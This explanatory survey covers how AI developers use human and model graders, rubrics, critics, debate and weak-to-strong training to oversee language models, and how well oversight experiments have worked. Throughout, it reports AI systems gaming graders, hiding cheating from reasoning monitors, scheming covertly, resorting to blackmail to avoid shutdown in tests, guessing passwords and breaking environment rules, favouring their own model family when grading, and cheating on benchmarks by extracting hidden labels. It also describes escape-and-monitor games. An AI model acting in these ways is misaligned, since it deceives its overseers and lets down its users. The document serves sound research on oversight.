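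A failed update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed that the ratings still matter. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version of GPT-4o flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests that the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

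### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of the human ratings with a model's. They wanted a chatbot that would not help people do harm. They wrote a short list of principles for it, which they called a constitution, and trained the chatbot in two stages.

In the first stage, the model answered a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the one that better fitted a given principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these picks and used it for reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT.

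The reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the one trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. So a model could apply written principles about harm at least as well as hired raters had applied their own judgment. But the experiment saved human labour on a task that people could already supervise, since most people can tell whether an answer explains how to pick a lock.

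It also produced an early case of a model gaming its AI grader. When trained too long, the model began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The grader was also overconfident. When it reasoned before choosing, it gave its choice a probability of nearly 100% every time, and restricting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better results.

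In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), says that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the later stages of training aim at behaviour that fits the constitution. Since reward models learn from rankings, something like the 2022 loop probably still runs, but these documents do not describe its current steps.

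Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, gives a more specific example in *Alignment is not solved*. In early 2025, models from several companies resorted to blackmail in tests where that was the way to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded by training on example answers, new reinforcement learning prompts and "synthetic reward modeling data", meaning comparisons that no person had made. Leike writes that such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and has stayed there. He calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

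### Rubrics and specifications

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves most of the judgment to the grader. A rubric divides the judgment into smaller questions. For the report on quantitative easing, it might award three points for giving the effect on interest rates with a source, three for a fair comparison period, and four for discussing the evidence against the conclusion. A grader model reads the report and decides which criteria it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of turning these decisions into a reward. If every criterion describes something desirable, it comes to

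R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is the number of points for a criterion, and g is 1 if the grader thinks the report meets it and 0 if not. A report that meets the first two criteria but ignores the contrary evidence gets 6/10. This closely resembles the checklist that Leike described in 2019 for judging research papers, except that no person makes the overall judgment.

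OpenAI has used a version of rule-based rewards to train its models since GPT-4. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader that answers simple questions about a reply, such as whether it contains an apology or lectures the user. OpenAI adds a weighted sum of the answers to the reward model's score. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

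For its reasoning models, starting with o1, OpenAI went further and taught the model the rules themselves. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure:

1. A model answers prompts with the relevant safety rules in front of it, and cites them in its reasoning.
2. A grader that also has the rules picks out the best attempts. OpenAI trains the model on these with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them.
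3. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores new answers against the rules. It sees the answers but not the reasoning, because OpenAI did not want to teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later applied deliberative alignment to covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an experimental version of o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of tests, down from 13% before the training. The researchers warned that part of the fall came from the model recognising more often that it was being tested.

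To train GPT-5, OpenAI had graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplied the two scores, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains. An answer earns no reward if it is clearly unsafe or completely unhelpful, whatever its other score.

All of this concerns safety rules, where a company can write down what it wants. Companies have since extended rubrics to general quality. DeepSeek reports training *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) on general tasks with a grader model and a separate rubric for each prompt. Google's critic also grades by rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric grading as a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers. Anthropic's June card refers to coding environments whose rewards depend on a model's judgment of how Claude behaved, but it doesn't include the criteria.

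Irving told 80,000 Hours he believed that since o1, companies had been asking a model to judge the result of a task, in addition to using verifiable rewards. He stressed that he did not know this for certain, since he had not worked at a laboratory in that period. Published accounts support his belief for several companies, but don't establish how far the practice extends. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better behaviour partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Models may have done much of that grading, but OpenAI doesn't say so there.

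It is also unclear how well rubrics work for the tasks that motivated the agenda. A grader can notice that a report leaves out a contradicting study only if someone already knows the study exists. Leike writes that Anthropic's scalable oversight team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that make a judge reason more didn't help much.

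### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision was meant to stop models from being rewarded for right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested it on competition mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these chances. A solution with 20 steps that are each 99% likely to be correct scores 0.82. If one step drops to 50%, the score falls to 0.41.

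The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and chose the highest-scoring solution to each. This gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems. Choosing with a reward model trained only on final answers gave 72.4%, and choosing the most common answer gave 69.6%. The experiment used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no chance to learn which kinds of wrong solutions the reward model scored highly. The result was still widely read as showing that process supervision was the better way to train a model.

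DeepSeek tried step-level rewards in training but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, because labels from a model were not good enough and labels from people would not scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a step-level reward model, which the developer then has to keep retraining. Rewards for final answers and correct formatting alone had raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

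DeepSeek agreed that step-level reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, which is all that Lightman and colleagues had shown. Its account gives no figures for the failed attempts, so it is weak evidence that nobody could make step-level rewards work. It is better evidence that anyone with an automatic check for the final answer can get most of the benefit without paying for 800,000 labels.

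Developers now have a second reason not to reward or penalise a model's reasoning steps, because the reasoning it writes before answering has become one of the main places where they look for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, found that when training penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind to Astra's reasoning. The original safety case for process supervision was that people could reward reasoning they approved of, but many developers now think they learn more from reasoning that nobody has rewarded.

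### From critiques to graders

Leike and colleagues' 2018 plan was for each AI system to help a person judge the next one. OpenAI researchers took the first step in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They trained a model to point out flaws in answers about short passages of text, such as an important omission from a summary. People who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped when someone had deliberately planted an error in a summary.

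The same experiments also found that models could often identify an answer as bad without being able to name a flaw that a person would accept. If that gap persists, an assistant will detect problems that the person it helps never learns about. Saunders and colleagues measured how much the critiques helped, but did not train a new system on the assisted judgments.

OpenAI returned to the idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them, and OpenAI then used RLHF to train the critic to find such bugs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated as flawless. Its main weakness was reporting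 bugs that didn't exist, which happened less often when a person worked with it.

CriticGPT is the closest that a major developer has come to using recursive reward modelling as Leike and colleagues proposed it. OpenAI used feedback to train CriticGPT, which then helped people make judgments that could train the next ChatGPT. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its labelling work, but it published no figures on how much these models improved the finished product.

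Later, the assistant model began making the judgments itself. In rubric-based training, for example, a model decides whether a report on quantitative easing discusses the contrary evidence, and its decision is used directly in the reward. People may write the rubric and check a sample of the grades. This training keeps the 2018 proposal's idea of dividing an evaluation into smaller questions that models answer. The proposal also had a person weigh those answers each time, but that step has mostly been dropped because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can make.

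This newer arrangement shows signs of recursion. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model graded its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. To prevent the grader from drifting, the company continued to train it with results from tasks with verifiable answers. It hoped that a grader that stayed accurate on mathematics and code would also be more reliable on essays.

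*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to grade mathematical proofs and another to check the grader. The grader lists a proof's flaws and scores it 0, ½ or 1. It could earn full reward by guessing the right score and making up the flaws, so DeepSeek trained the second model to check whether the flaws were real and included its score in the grader's reward. The average quality of the critiques, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds, the graders labelled new proofs without human help. The method also brings back a form of process supervision, because the reward depends on the whole argument instead of the final answer. Nobody has reported similar success with policy reports. Proofs are easier to grade because they have a definite standard of correctness and a trained mathematician can settle disputes about them.

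The evidence from the largest companies is vaguer. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was the first model it had trained with other models in a significant supervising role. OpenAI had already used AI graders for years, so it presumably meant something more extensive. The other models may have graded answers, watched the training run for misbehaviour, or both.

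Anthropic is clearer about how it uses earlier models to monitor training, which is separate from their use in rewards. While training Mythos 5, it sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 summarised these in layers and rated each summary for anything surprising or worrying, and researchers read a selection. As in the novel-summarising project of 2021, people supervised text they had not read. Each generation of models helps people inspect the next, as the 2018 proposal intended, but the findings go to researchers, who decide what to change.

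Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow along such a chain, and nobody has settled this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to do so. If a model like this graded its successors, the bias would always favour its own family, so more grading would not average it out.

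### How models game their graders

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation. The grader's score J for an answer y is

J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + ε

where r is the answer's real quality, B is the sum of the grader's biases and ε is random noise. Noise averages out over many answers, but training raises whichever of r and B is easier to raise. If a grader is impressed by length and confidence, a model can gain as much from a longer, more confident report as from a more accurate one, and usually with less effort.

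Mahmoud and colleagues measured the extent of this. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B as grader. At regular intervals, they examined the rubric criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the same answers. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

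| Grader | Subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The most common grading mistake was to mark a criterion as met when it had two requirements and the answer satisfied only one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from the reward.

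Even with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model to the original only when they used the rubrics. When they compared the same answers without rubrics, they preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In this case the graders mostly applied the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics rewarded good content and did little to penalize padding and errors. Leike and colleagues had warned about this kind of incomplete checklist in 2018.

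These were small research models, and GPT-4o-mini is a cheap and dated grader, so the figures don't carry over to commercial training. But OpenAI found the same weakness when testing its own products. It says in the Astra card that longer answers have more chances to satisfy HealthBench's criteria, so it deducts points for length. The deduction lowered Astra's score on the professional version from 68.2 to 64.7.

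Researchers have proposed several fixes for flawed rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model isn't always trained against the same criteria. Removing between 30% and 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training. Neither method helps with a flaw that no person or model has thought of.

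### Learning to care about the grader

A more worrying possibility is that models learn a general habit of working out what the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this habit in versions of o3 taken from successive points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

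Asking a model whether it cares about its grader is unreliable, and so is telling it in a prompt what the grader likes, because it may not believe the prompt. The researchers instead trained the model on invented articles and textbooks until it absorbed a belief. They did this twice for each version of o3. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while users or the developer's leadership prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

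grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the grader dislikes them)

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Because users always want the opposite of what the grader wants, a model that put users first would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so the gap can't be explained by a model writing more comprehensions just because it read about them.

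The gap grew from the early versions of o3 to the late ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap stayed small. The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the job. This belief affected the early version's behaviour much less.

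To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. The average gap for gpt-oss-120B rose from 33 points to 86. The gap for Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the behaviour only weakly.

The experiment does not show that the deployed version of o3 behaved this way, because that version had safety training and the models in the experiment did not. Some of the invented documents also described graders that check answers automatically, so AI grading is not the only possible cause. Still, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's preference for the grader over users and developers. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines a model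 as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. Such a model can behave perfectly for as long as it believes good behaviour will be rewarded, so tests of its alignment would measure its beliefs about the grader.

System cards report related signs in more recent models. To study a version of Mythos 5 during training, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In coding environments with AI graders that could be exploited, the model increasingly represented that it would be graded, and sometimes how to please the grader, almost always without writing this down. When researchers suppressed these representations, the changes were mainly superficial, such as fewer remarks about how carefully the model was following instructions. Anthropic cautions that the tool can produce false readings and that the final model differed in important ways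 from the version studied.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted only open mentions of a grader. The model made them in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed roughly constant. In environments meant to teach good values, the rate was about 5% by the end of training. That figure may matter more, because a model that knows it is being trained to be honest might learn to be honest only in training. Anthropic adds that most of these mentions did not lead to cheating, and that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in cheating during training about as rarely as any recent model. OpenAI reports that reasoning about graders increased slightly while it trained Astra, though the increase varied between datasets.

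An unnoticed flaw in a reward can affect a model's behaviour on other tasks, as one case from the Mythos 5.1 run shows. A small fraction of the computer-use tasks opened on a login screen, but the developers had forgotten to supply a password, and the model earned rewards by guessing common ones. In a later test with different tasks, it tried to guess credentials every time, as did Anthropic's other models, and in about 20% of attempts it went further in breaking the rules of its environment. Researchers found the problem by reading records themselves, which worked because a guessed password is easy to recognise. They removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

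### Debate and amplification

No leading developer has reported using debate or amplification to train a model that it deployed. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment, and Deep Cogito names its method after amplification but has explained little about how it works. Irving guesses that the large companies plan to combine training in good character, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. By scalable oversight he means models that supervise themselves as they grow stronger, a description broad enough to cover every AI grader in this section. The table lists the methods the companies have documented, but they may use others they have not published.

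| Method | Documented use | Source | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Trained InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 |
| RLHF | Workers choose between Claude's answers | Anthropic | 2026 |
| AI feedback from written principles | Claude ranks possible answers using its constitution | Anthropic's announcement of the constitution | 2026 |
| Grading against a specification | Trained OpenAI's o-series reasoning models | Guan, Joglekar and colleagues | 2024 |
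| Grading against rubrics | Part of the reward for Gemini 2.5 | Google | 2025 |
| Grading against rubrics | General tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 2025 |
| Step-level process supervision | Tried for DeepSeek-R1 and not adopted | DeepSeek | 2025 |
| AI critiques for human raters | OpenAI began adding them to its labelling work | McAleese and colleagues | 2024 |
| Recursive reward modelling | No full use; one grader checks another in DeepSeekMath-V2 | Shao and colleagues | 2025 |
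| Debate | None in a deployed model; one experiment with a Gemini model | Kenton and colleagues | 2026 |
| Amplification | None by a leading developer; Deep Cogito uses the name | Clay | 2025 |

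## Has measured oversight performance improved?

Some scores have risen sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had found ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Their methods closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, whereas human researchers had closed 23%. But that figure comes from one data set, and one of the agents' better methods made no detectable difference when Anthropic tried it at commercial scale. Experiments with human overseers have produced smaller gains, or none. Hardly any of these studies repeats an earlier one, so together they don't show a trend.

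As in the debate experiments, a test of oversight requires a trusted answer that the overseer lacks. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and put the overseer at a disadvantage by choosing people without expertise, giving them too little time, or using a small AI model instead.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then check the result. The model is in the middle because it knows more than the non-experts but is less reliable than the experts. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors judge the outcome. If laypeople can tell when they have succeeded before they hear from the doctors, there is some reason to trust the same procedure where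 no expert exists.

The first large test came from Anthropic. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on school, university and professional exams. QuALITY, which New York University's debate experiments also used, contains questions about short stories, and participants had five minutes for each one. For both sets, participants chatted freely with a 52-billion-parameter model, then picked one of four answers and said how confident they were.

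| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants worked out some sensible tactics. They asked the model for separate facts before asking the full question, asked it whether each answer was true or false, and restarted the conversation between questions to see whether it contradicted itself. With stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

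The test was ambitious but small, with ten participants, five for each set of questions, and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded from the results one person in each group who far outscored the others when working alone, because someone who beats the model unaided isn't a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which no real overseer would get. Confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. When the group's combined vote gave an exam answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time.

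### Later tests with people

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer another possible explanation for the result on exam questions. They suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This strategy would beat either the person or the model alone, but it would stop working once the model knew everything the person knew. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants were less likely to get an MMLU question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This doesn't settle the matter, because participants may have had longer conversations about harder questions. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the gain on stories, where participants could check the text.

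Recchia and colleagues then ran a test in which people could rely less on what they already knew. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its first answer was right on three of the four questions. The instructions recommended the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its first answer.

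Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers, a minimal version of debate. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

A second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online after reading GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list averaged 73% accuracy, and those without it averaged 74%. Both groups were therefore about as accurate as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without doing any research. The research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

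This is consistent with a 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

Google DeepMind had more success by asking people to check only the cases where an AI had low confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini and had an AI fact-checker with a search engine rate each one as accurate or not. It rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed. Its ratings were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the AI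 the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct ratings than the AI alone.

The researchers also tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence helped when the AI was right, but people also followed it when it was wrong. Accuracy improved overall only when people saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out, without a verdict. With that help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

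When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made the raters perform worse. The researchers had also picked the 62% threshold because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so the combined figures are probably slightly too favorable.

### When accuracy rewards deference

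In both of these studies the model was right most of the time, so an overseer could score well by agreeing with it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes the extreme case, a judge that believes whatever the model says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it argued for the right answer to simple mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate without overseeing anything, and would still believe the model if it started lying.

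They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs each question twice, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. If the judge gives the true answer a probability p(true) in the first run and the false answer a probability p(false) in the second, then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

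If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

In a small trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, models with a calculator argued about the answers to 100 school mathematics problems before a judge, GPT-4o mini, that had no calculator. The trial used a variant of the measure equal to twice the gap between the two probabilities, so the maximum score was 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. With no arguments, the score was 1.24, so debate added little to what the judge could work out alone, and hearing from a single persuasive expert did a lot of harm. That harm is a further reason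 to discount some of debate's margin over consultancy in earlier experiments.

Most oversight experiments before 2025 did not report a comparable score, and judge accuracy can be converted into this score only in a simultaneous debate. The score also depends on a model lying competently when told to.

### How success falls as the gap grows

A method that works when the overseer is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the overseer is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the decline by having language models of different strengths play four games against each other. One side, the Guard, tries to keep control, and the other, the Houdini, tries to escape it:

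- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- **Debate.** The judge is the Guard, and the debaters are Houdinis.
- **Backdoor code.** One model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the other inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** An AI at an invented company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether it got out.

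The researchers rated players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. The study then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In debate, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not, so greater general ability favoured the overseer. In backdoor code, it helped the attacker more than the inspector, though mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked.

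Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. Smaller steps are individually safer, so there is a best number of them for each game. With the best number and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

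| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would get 50%. The rates fall further with larger gaps. Engels and colleagues compare these rates with civil aviation, where American rules require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

It would be a mistake to read these percentages as forecasts, because nobody ran the chains, the models pretended to be hostile only because a prompt told them to, and a real monitor could refuse to run a program it didn't understand. The general pattern is more believable than the percentages. Oversight gets worse as the gap between model and overseer widens, at a rate that depends heavily on the task, so an improvement in overseers' scores means little unless we also know how far ahead the model was.

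### Learning from a weaker teacher

The experiments so far test whether an overseer reaches the right verdict. Other researchers assume that many verdicts will be wrong and study what a strong model learns from them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human overseer with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the larger model becomes more accurate than the small model that taught it.

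This is possible because the strong model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to specify which task people want done. With unlimited data, though, a student trained only to match its teacher would also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

The usual score is PGR, which Kenton and colleagues also used for debate. Its general form here is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

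The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 81%. Then

PGR = (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70%

A student that copies its teacher perfectly scores 60%, for a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 standard language tests, the strongest students often recovered more than half of the gap, though with the weakest teacher they recovered only about 25%. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed raised the 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost useless, but training a series of models of increasing size, each taught by the one before, helped.

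The results were worst on the task closest to real oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, and finding the best moment to stop required the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that what the student can achieve depends on how accurate and well calibrated its teacher is, and that too much training on the teacher's labels hurts.

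### Agents searching for better methods

PGR suits automated research because it is a single number that a computer can calculate. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy worked on its own from a different starting direction, proposing ideas, training models and submitting predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The copies shared findings on a forum. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers is better.

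Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Both figures come from the same models and data, so this is good evidence that better methods existed and that the agents could find them. It is less clear how much better the agents were than people, since the researchers tuned existing methods and had far fewer hours.

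One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works like this:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which answer is better, in several wordings and with the answers in both orders.
2. Use its replies to estimate how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each kind of example.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own view into a probability, and train the strong model on those probabilities.
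4. Repeat the estimate twice with the newly trained model.

Most of the correction comes from the strong model itself, so the method can only work if that model starts with usable preferences. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its commercial training system, the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise, because the base model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences in the wrong way, but they had not tested a better one.

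Two methods used on the chat data had mixed results when applied to checking mathematics and code with only their settings changed. The best method beat the human-tuned baselines on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained guesses were poorer.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They bypassed the teacher on the mathematics data by choosing the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right, and on the code data by running the programs. They also uncovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Unlimited submissions let them keep whichever random starting point happened to score best. The researchers chose the chat data for the main search because it was harder to cheat on, but they concede that the test set had in effect become part of the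 search. The true figure is therefore probably below 0.97, and the successful transfer to other data is more convincing than the record score.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, suggests that a wider set of tests helps. Wen and colleagues' agents had searched on a single data set. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten faults, such as flattery and deception, in small open models, and required them to improve on three to five benchmarks at once for each fault. The leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and those the researchers tested further worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks for them already exist. They name scalable oversight as an example of the harder kind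 of problem, where flawed human judgment would let an agent's mistakes through.

### Can scores from different years be compared?

Results from different years mostly can't be compared. The closest thing to a common test is QuALITY, whose stories researchers have used in oversight experiments since 2022. People helped by a chatbot scored 77% in 2022, and judges of human debates scored 84% in 2023. But the chatbot users chose between four answers, where guessing would score 25%, and could search the story. The debate judges chose between two, where guessing would score 50%, and saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

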